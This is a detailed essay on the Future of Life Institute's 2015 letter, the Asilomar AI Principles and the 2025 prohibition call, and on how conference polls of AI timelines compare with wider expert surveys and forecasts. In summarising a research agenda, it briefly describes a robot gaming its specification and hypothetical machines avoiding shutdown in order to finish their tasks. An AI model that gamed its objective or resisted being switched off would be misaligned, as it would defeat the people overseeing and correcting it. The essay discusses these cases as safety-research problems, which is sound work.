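After each conference, FLI published a text for people to sign, and neither gives a date for human-level AI or superintelligence. The first was an open letter, released on 11 January 2015, a week after the Puerto Rico meeting. More than 70 researchers had signed it by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge risk centre. The count has since passed 11,000.

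### The 2015 letter and its research priorities

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), doesn't contain the words "human-level AI" or "superintelligence". The signatories agreed that AI research "is progressing steadily" and that its impact on society would probably grow. They concluded that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, and that it could start immediately. Galef (2015) was a little bolder in FLI's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, writing that "rapid progress" made the research timely, whereas the signatories had called progress only steady.

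People with very different timelines signed the open letter. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, whose company expected human-level AI around 2030, both signed. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni signed too, though Etzioni said in the same year that human-level AI would not arrive even in twenty years. Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks are not on FLI's list of prominent signatories.

Human-level AI comes up only in a longer document that shares the letter's title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The letter recommended it for its examples of useful research. It was written with input from the Puerto Rico guests and sorts the technical work under four headings. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validity checks that a system meeting the specification does what people wanted. A robot vacuum told to pick up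 as much dirt as possible can meet that specification by dumping its dirt and picking it up again. Security keeps outsiders from manipulating the system, and control lets people correct it once it is running.

The same four headings appear twice, first for current systems and then for far more capable ones. In the second half, verification covers machines that rewrite themselves, and control covers machines that avoid being switched off because that would stop them from finishing their task. A researcher who thought human-level AI was two hundred years away could support all the work in the first half, and much of it would also lay groundwork for the second.

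Russell and colleagues justified the second half by arguing that if there is a "non-negligible probability" that researchers will succeed "in the foreseeable future" in building machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, then some extra research is worth funding now. They admitted that estimates of this probability "vary widely between researchers", but thought few would confidently call it negligible. They quoted Rutherford's "moonshine", which Stuart Russell had used in his Puerto Rico talk. They also quoted Richard Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, less than seven years before a spacecraft flew past Venus.

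"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gave no number for "non-negligible" and no length for "the foreseeable future". In his 2016 survey, Etzioni used 25 years as the foreseeable horizon. Counting from 2015, the condition would then concern the chance of success by roughly 2040, which Richard Sutton put at 50% and Etzioni would have put far lower. But people could sign the letter without accepting the condition.

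"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence," the paper that accompanied the 2015 open letter, quoted a report from a panel that Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired in 2008–2009. The panel's members felt "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but wanted researchers to define the idea better and study how likely it was.

### How FLI drafted the principles

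The official account of the drafting is the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). It has five steps:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, and made a long list of views on how people should manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and boiled the list down to a set of principles.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the guests, who suggested improvements and additions, and revised the set heavily.
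4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised set. They produced new principles, better wordings and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle.
5. The organisers surveyed all the guests on every version. The final list has 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of participants.

FLI doesn't name the reports in its account. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, mentioned earlier sets of principles from Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House. He called FLI's list "something like a meta-analysis" of such proposals (Conn, 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*).

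The small groups had very different experiences. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), Selman remembered people reacting to most of the principles with "well of course this sounds good" and modifying a few. At Scott Siskind's table, a Harvard philosophy professor led a calm discussion that reached what seemed in hindsight the obvious answer. Siskind's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows", according to Slate Star Codex.

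FLI doesn't seem to have published the competing versions, the vote on each, or the principles that failed, so outsiders can't check whether any draft included a date.

### What the 90% rule did to dates

If all 149 guests listed in the booklet voted, a principle could pass with 14 people against it. Those 14 could be different people each time, so up to 70 guests, nearly half the conference, could have rejected at least one of the five principles on longer-term issues. FLI's figure applies to each principle separately, and the share of guests who supported the whole list may have been much lower.

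The rule also made it almost impossible for a principle with a date to be adopted. Suppose someone had proposed "Human-level AI is at least 50% likely by 2047", using the median that Max Tegmark reports from Asilomar. About half of the people polled had a later date, so they should have voted against it. To win 90% of the vote, the proposal would have needed a much later year. In the previous section's invented poll of eleven researchers, the first year that works is 2200, because the tenth answer is 2200 and the eleventh is "never". Almost everyone could have signed a principle about 2200, but it would have been useless for planning.

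This is an inference from the voting rule. FLI's account doesn't mention anyone proposing a date or give a reason for leaving dates out. According to FLI, the organisers sought the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist", by looking for overlap. Selman told Conn a few weeks later that there was "no consensus" on when superhuman AI would emerge or how broad its abilities would be.

The organisers don't seem to have opposed forecasting. The workshop before the conference included a panel on prediction, with FLI's Anthony Aguirre among the speakers, according to Conn's programme. Aguirre also told Gizmodo that "clear assessments and forecasts" would be a good starting point for deciding how seriously to take AI. The organisers most likely left out dates because they wanted a list of things the guests agreed on, and the guests disagreed about dates. They may also have wanted to keep the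 sceptics involved. That motive would fit the care they took over the title of the Puerto Rico conference, but no published statement confirms it.

### Capability Caution

The last five principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come under the heading "Longer-term Issues". The only other hint of a timescale is in the introduction, where FLI says AI will offer opportunities "in the decades and centuries ahead". FLI is describing AI's benefits there and doesn't predict when any milestone will be reached.

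The first of the five, Capability Caution, reads "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future ..." It is about how capable AI can become and doesn't mention timing. Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI in 2029, could accept it. So could the researcher who had told Etzioni that superintelligence was probably centuries away, or someone who thought human-level AI was probably impossible but wasn't sure.

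Only people who are certain that AI capabilities have an upper limit would have to reject the Asilomar principle against strong assumptions about such limits, and it isn't clear who those people are. Brooks was certain that superhuman AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, which is a strong assumption about the next few decades but sets no limit on the centuries after that.

The principle is a one-sided warning, against assuming that AI has limits but not against assuming that it has none. Selman agreed with it because he thought it was wrong to assume either that machines would reach superhuman intelligence or that they couldn't. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) reported that some experts expected human-level or superhuman AI within a couple of decades and others never. She took the principle to mean that, until there is evidence, it is safer to assume "there are no upper limits".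 That is a much stronger claim than the principle makes, because not knowing AI's limits is no reason to think it has none.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the stronger version. He wanted AI safety researchers to plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, because if they were wrong "we will still be in great shape". The argument omits the downside of preparing, which is small for a research programme but could be large for a law that holds back useful technology.

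Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed the principles but told Conn that this one "bothers me". He thought it implied that AI would become superhuman "very soon", and that this implication would distract people from job losses and from terrorists using AI. The principle doesn't contain the word "soon" or anything like it. Still, Weld had a point about the context, because people seldom warn each other about a possibility they think is centuries away.

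### The other four longer-term principles

Under the Importance principle, people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its effects, since it "could represent a profound change" for life on Earth. The principle doesn't define "advanced", and "could" commits signatories to very little. Guru Banavar of IBM strongly agreed with it, but he was thinking of machines that work with people. According to Conn (2017), in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, he called autonomous AI "too far out". Toby Walsh, an AI professor who also signed, complained that the principle would be equally true of the steam engine. He was right, though few people at the conference would have said that the steam engine might bring about a successor to humanity.

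Under the Asilomar principle on risks, planning for risks, especially "catastrophic or existential" ones, should be in proportion to their expected impact. Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so the right amount of planning depends heavily on a forecast. Two signatories could both accept the principle but want budgets a thousand times apart because their probabilities differ by that much.

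Lin worried that a huge harm would swamp the calculation however unlikely it was. His example was a catastrophe affecting everyone, with a probability of 0.000001%. Even if it killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected number of deaths would be 75, too few to swamp the calculation. His worry becomes serious if future generations count. With 10^16 possible future lives at stake, the same probability gives an expected loss of 100 million lives.

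Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that attention to a risk should depend on how much good it will do, because nobody can reduce some large risks. He also found the principle vague, and offered a version with "more teeth" in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017). In his wording, machines that match or exceed people at learning and planning across many domains pose "enormous global accident risks" if developers mishandle them, and the task calls for "extraordinary care". With the drafts missing, this is the closest thing to a rival text, and it evidently didn't need a date either, even to sound much more alarmed.

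The **Recursive Self-Improvement** principle requires developers to put strict safety and control measures on AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could "rapidly" increase their quality or number. This is the principle closest to the dispute about takeoff, but it is compatible with both sides. Dileep George, who had argued in Puerto Rico that an intelligence explosion would limit itself, could accept it as easily as Nick Bostrom. "Rapidly" might mean days or decades. The word "designed" also leaves a gap, since a system could greatly speed up AI research without being designed to improve itself.

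Under the Common Good principle, developers should build superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit all of humanity, not one country or company. This is the only one of the 23 Asilomar principles that mentions superintelligence by name, and it sets a condition for building superintelligence without predicting that anyone will. Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious of the principles, because people would first have to work out which ideals they share.

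### Platitudes, omissions and signatures

Siskind thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", such as the one that everyone should benefit from AI. Watching brilliant people argue over them reminded him of sensory deprivation tanks, where people hallucinate because they have too little sensory input. He wasn't writing about Capability Caution in particular, but the comparison fits that principle. Weld read "very soon" into it and Yampolskiy read into it a duty to prepare for the worst, though it contains neither.

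However, Capability Caution does rule out certainty that superintelligence will never happen. About a quarter of the researchers in Etzioni's survey had said it never would, and anyone sure of that would have had to vote no. At least 90% of a conference that included several well-known sceptics voted yes. This shows that few guests were prepared to defend a confident "never", but it isn't evidence about 2047.

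When Gizmodo raised the first principle, that research should aim at "beneficial intelligence", Aguirre defended its vagueness, saying, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". He was talking about benefit, so the remark is only indirect evidence about why the longer-term principles are so open to interpretation.

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who was a guest in Puerto Rico but wasn't invited to Asilomar, refused to sign the Asilomar principles. The principles call for explanations when AI causes harm or takes part in a court's decision. Hibbard (2017) thought this was much too narrow in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*. He wanted developers to tell everyone what each advanced AI system is for and how it works, because such systems could manipulate people too subtly for them to notice. He answered the objection that this would help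 criminals by saying that AI systems need large amounts of electricity, computing power and data, so governments could detect secret ones.

Hibbard's complaint isn't about dates, but the 90% rule may be relevant to it too. Google and DeepMind had 18 guests at Asilomar. If everyone voted, those 18 could have blocked any principle, and they had an obvious reason to block a duty to reveal how their products work. There is no evidence that they did this or that anyone at the conference proposed Hibbard's principle. But a rule that requires near-unanimity will tend to exclude principles that go against the interests of an organised minority, and Hibbard was right to see that as a weakness.

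Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the principles are vague, that the public had no part in writing them, and that the principles assume AI will become superintelligent. The last charge doesn't fit the text, which only warns against assuming that it can't. Blue and Hogan also wrongly list Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the AI industry, as absent from the conference; FLI's caption to the group photograph includes her. Their complaint about priorities is harder to answer. Five of the 23 principles deal with longer-term issues, while people already harmed by automated systems had little say in the list. Whether five is too many depends partly on how far away advanced AI is, which the principles leave out.

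In return for avoiding dates, FLI got a long and varied list of signatories. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution that reproduces the principles, counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. LeCun was among those who agreed to them, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a guide to such statements. The best evidence that a date would have put people off signing is Weld, who signed but was uneasy about a date he thought was only implied. But some sceptics may not have cared much whether there was a date, since most of the principles are about matters such as privacy, weapons and shared prosperity, and they could have signed for those.

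### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025 FLI launched a much more demanding statement. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The 2017 Asilomar principles had also cited a lack of consensus, but about what AI could become, and as a reason to keep an open mind.

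This time FLI did give a date, but in the press release and not in the statement itself. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (FLI's website now dates the release to March 2026), wrote that leading AI experts believe superintelligence is "less than ten years away", which means before October 2035 if counted from the launch. Hardin didn't say which experts, how many or how likely they thought it was. Because the statement gives no date, a person who expected superintelligence in 2090 could still sign it. The date in the press release helps the campaign, because a ban is far more urgent if superintelligence might exist within ten years than if it is centuries off.

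The ten years are also hard to compare with the conference polls, because Hardin defined superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", while Tegmark's definition of human-level AI requires a machine to match people at *every* cognitive task. A machine that beat everyone at nine tasks out of ten and failed at the tenth would be superintelligent by the press release's definition but not yet human-level by Tegmark's.

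Even so, opinion had clearly moved. Yoshua Bengio's Asilomar slides had the heading "Still Far Away", but he signed the statement and said in the release that leading AI systems could overtake most people at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". Russell also signed, and said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The policy analyst Dean Ball opposed the call in a debate with Tegmark on The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, emphasising experimentation, competition and the practical difficulties of such a policy.

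More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the launch. The count later passed 134,000, over twenty times the total for the Asilomar principles. But the press release doesn't name Hassabis, LeCun or Musk among the supporters, although all three had signed the 2015 open letter.

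## The conference polls compared with larger surveys and later forecasts

FLI kept dates out of the texts it asked people to sign, so the only collective dates from either conference are the medians of its attendee polls, which were 2045 or 2055 for Puerto Rico and 2047 for Asilomar. Other researchers asked AI specialists similar questions in the same years and published much more about their methods.

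*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the survey that Bostrom showed in Puerto Rico. He and Müller wrote to 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni sent his question about superintelligence to 193 Fellows of AI's main professional association, and 80 answered, according to Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

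The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace led rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which covered people who had recently published in six leading AI research venues. The first two rounds covered only two of those venues, the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

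| Poll or survey | Population | Answers | Response rate | What machines must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | AI researchers at the conference | About 30 at most | Not published | Reach human level; exact wording not published | 2045 or 2055 |
| Asilomar, 2017 | Probably AI experts at the conference | Not published | Not published | Not published | 2047 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two conference audiences, Greek AI researchers, most-cited AI authors | 170 | 31% | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 (2040 to 2050 by group) |
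| Etzioni, 2016 | Fellows of the main AI association | 80 | 41% | Reach superintelligence | None; 92% said over 25 years or never |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 17% | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors in six venues | 2,778 | 15% | The same | 2047 |

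The last column mixes two kinds of date. Müller and Bostrom took the median of their respondents' 50% dates, excluding seven people who answered "never". Grace's team asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. Their 2047 date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

The two methods can give different dates for the same opinions. Suppose three of five researchers think human-level AI is 55% likely by 2040, and the other two think it is 5% likely. The median 50% date is before 2040, because three of the five dates are. But the average probability for 2040 is 35%, so the average curve reaches 50% some time later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. A median like FLI's may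 therefore differ by some years from an AI Impacts date even if the two groups hold the same opinions.

### Every task or every occupation

The wording of the question matters far more. In 2016 Grace's team asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined answer was a 50% chance within about 45 years. The team asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their answer was a 50% chance within about 120 years.

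This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does, better and for less money, they can do the surgeon's job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was about 75 years later. In the 2022 survey, the dates for tasks and occupations were 2060 and 2164, and in the 2023 survey they were 2047 and 2116. Each person got only one of the questions, so no individual was being inconsistent. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

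Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the two questions differ, but they suggest several possible causes. People may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also be predicting when employers will adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider feasibility. Another possible cause is that only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

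The order of the questions looks like a particularly good explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, they probably gave later dates for all occupations.

The forecasts also depended on whether respondents supplied years or probabilities. In 2023, half of the respondents got fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half got fixed years and supplied the probabilities. The first group put the 50% date for every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The difference was in the same direction in the earlier surveys, and nobody knows which method is more accurate.

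A poll with unpublished wording is therefore very hard to use. If "tasks" and "occupations" can produce answers 75 years apart, a small change of wording could easily account for the ten years between FLI's two figures for Puerto Rico, or for the fall from 2055 to 2047. It's also unclear whether the guests had physical work in mind, or whether the machines had to be cheaper than people. Tegmark's definition of human-level AI covers only cognitive tasks and doesn't mention cost, so people who answered with it in mind should have given earlier dates than AI Impacts' respondents. The only published hint about the question's form is FLI's description, "how many years from now", which suggests that guests supplied a year for a fixed probability. That form also produces earlier dates.

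### Who answers, and who is watching

Designed surveys have selection problems too. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence replied, compared with 10% of the Greek researchers. The AGI enthusiasts made up 72 of the 170 respondents. Their median forecast was 2040, the same as the combined median, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts.

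People who reject the whole question are especially likely to be missing from the results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, and three answered. Two of the three were among the most-cited authors, and both gave earlier dates than was typical of that group. Three answers are weak evidence, and none came from a sceptic like Dreyfus.

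AI Impacts tried harder to avoid the problem. According to its *FAQ*, the team wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, paid those who took part, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". The response rate of 15% still leaves room for bias, but the team looked up details of people who hadn't replied to measure it. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, so this known bias made the published date slightly too late.

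Whether people answer in front of their colleagues also matters. Müller and Bostrom's respondents filled in a web form, and the organisers promised to anonymise their answers. At the 2006 conference where 82% of those polled said "more than 50 years" or "never", people voted with wireless devices. FLI hasn't said whether its guests wrote their answers down or raised their hands. A show of hands would probably have pulled the answers closer together, though it's hard to say towards which date, because some guests felt pressure to take AI risk seriously and others to sound cautious about progress.

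### Ford's interviews and the 2026 summit

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI and asked each for the year by which human-level AI was at least 50% likely. The 18 who answered gave dates from 2029 to 2200, with an average of 2099 and a median between 2088 and 2098.

At least eight of Ford's 23 had been at Asilomar: Yoshua Bengio, Bostrom, Etzioni, Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Ford interviewed them only a year or two after the conference, yet his median was more than forty years later than the one Tegmark reports from it. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. If the eighteen had been a random sample of some larger group, that group's median would very probably lie between 2068 and 2118, the fifth-earliest and fifth-latest answers. But Ford chose people for their prominence,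 not at random, and he included Rodney Brooks, who attended neither FLI conference.

Sixteen of the eighteen answered anonymously. The two who let Ford print their names, Kurzweil (2029) and Brooks (2200), gave the earliest and latest dates, so the named forecasts show both ends of the range but none of the answers in between. Thirteen of the answers were a whole number of decades after 2018, such as 2068 or 2118. Most of these experts had evidently picked a round number of years, which is a good reason not to give much weight to the difference between 2045 and 2047.

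A more recent poll comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. As in AI Impacts' surveys, they asked about feasibility, not adoption.

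The median year given for a 50% chance was 2033. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045. Forty-eight people also gave a year for a 25% chance, with a median of 2030. Several respondents thought that including physical jobs had made their answers later. One would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work done on a computer.

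These dates are very early for a question about jobs. The definition allows machines to fail at a tenth of all roles, which may include the jobs that led AI Impacts' respondents to say 2116. Selection must explain some of the remaining difference, since people who think AGI is a century away seldom devote their careers to its dangers. Still, the organisers published the definition, the number of answers and the spread, so readers can see what the 59 people agreed about, which they can't do with FLI's polls of a similar group.

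### Whether the conference guests were early

The best way to test whether the choice of respondents affects a poll's results is to ask different groups the same question, as Müller and Bostrom did. Only their AGI enthusiasts gave notably early dates, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a review and survey of such forecasts, also finds that AGI groups have the shortest timelines. But conference audiences aren't always optimistic. The philosophy audience in Müller and Bostrom's survey wasn't, and a 2006 conference audience was very doubtful.

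It is harder to tell whether FLI's guests gave earlier or later dates than survey respondents. The two figures for Puerto Rico fall on either side of the most-cited authors' 2050. The Asilomar figure is earlier than the 2061 that AI Impacts had obtained a few months before, but the form of the question could explain most of the gap. In 2023, the respondents who supplied years gave 17 years, about 70% of the combined figure of 24 for everyone. If the proportion was the same in 2016, those who supplied years would have given about 32 years instead of 45, or a date of 2048.

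Walsh's own survey counts against that explanation. He put Müller and Bostrom's question to AI and robotics researchers in early 2017, around the time of the Asilomar conference, and the median dates they gave for a 50% chance were in the 2060s. They also answered in years, and for a milestone that sounds easier than doing every task. The Asilomar guests probably did expect human-level AI somewhat earlier than the wider field, by perhaps ten years. There is no good evidence that the Puerto Rico guests differed from the wider field in either direction.

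The Asilomar speakers differed from the field more clearly on the length of the takeoff. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely superintelligence was within two years, and within thirty, of machines reaching the milestone in their survey. The median answers were 10% and 75%, or 5% and 50% among the most-cited authors. In 2023 AI Impacts' respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and 60% within thirty, almost the same as in 2016. A typical researcher therefore thought a takeoff of days very unlikely, while the superintelligence panel treated it as one of the main possibilities.

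Adding thirty years to 2047 doesn't make 2077 the field's date for superintelligence. If the chance of human-level AI by 2047 is 50%, and the chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that is 60%, the chance that both happen on schedule is only 30%. Superintelligence could also arrive by 2077 if human-level AI came after 2047 and superintelligence followed more quickly, but the surveys don't give a probability for that.

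### How the dates stand in December 2026

In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. In the autumn 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved by thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047. The guests at Asilomar had given the same date nearly seven years earlier.

Forecast dates have since moved much earlier. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, both prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power and hardware investment now centre on the 2030s.

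The most closely argued recent forecast also gives one of the earliest dates. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a small group that regularly publishes timelines, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that theirs had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. By this they mean roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

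Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected this milestone in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would be fairly close to human-level AI in Tegmark's sense.

The main reason for the change was that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was doing more of the research. Lifland's group calculated that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening so soon. When they extrapolated the new trend in several ways, nearly all the dates fell between early 2027 and the middle of 2028.

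This is serious evidence, but much of it depends on one estimate, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The group also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in the modelling. The forecasters moved their date by more than a year in one autumn, and they could move it back the next.

In the same month, Croxton (2026) wrote in the news report *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That is the early end of a range, so it isn't comparable with a median of 2047.

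The writer Todd (2026) compared a large number of forecasts of this kind with AI progress over the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly.

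Todd scored his own forecasts too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was bolder than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed that by July.

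The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys seem to have made the largest forecasting error. In 2023 they thought AI would need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Respondents in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by the end of 2027.

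However, Todd also found that most forecasters, himself included, had been right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This resembles the contrast between AI Impacts' two questions, because machines have taken on very hard tasks well before whole occupations. Todd's scoring is therefore a good reason to bring forward the date for cognitive tasks, but less so for all jobs.

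The dates from Puerto Rico and Asilomar look late on this evidence, probably by ten years or more. Nobody has shown them to be wrong, since a 50% date of 2047 leaves an even chance of an earlier arrival. If a guest at Asilomar gave that date and assumed that human-level AI had the same chance of arriving each year until it came, the guest's chance of arrival by the end of 2027 was 1 − 0.5^(11/30), or about 22%. If human-level AI does arrive next year, that guest's forecast will have been too late but not unreasonable. For someone who told Ford 2200, the same calculation gives less than 4%, and an arrival next year would count heavily against that person's view of AI.

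Statements with a deadline are easier to judge. The Winograd forecast held for the two years it covered. Müller and Bostrom mention a 1972 poll in which some computer scientists expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years, which plainly had not happened by 1992. Etzioni said in 2015 that human-level intelligence would not arrive even in twenty years, so an arrival before 2035 would prove him wrong. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is still open and looks much more plausible than when he spoke at Asilomar.

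The two conference polls can't be scored even this way, because FLI published no probabilities for earlier years. Grace's team did publish them, and its 2023 respondents gave, on average, a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027, which is next year.
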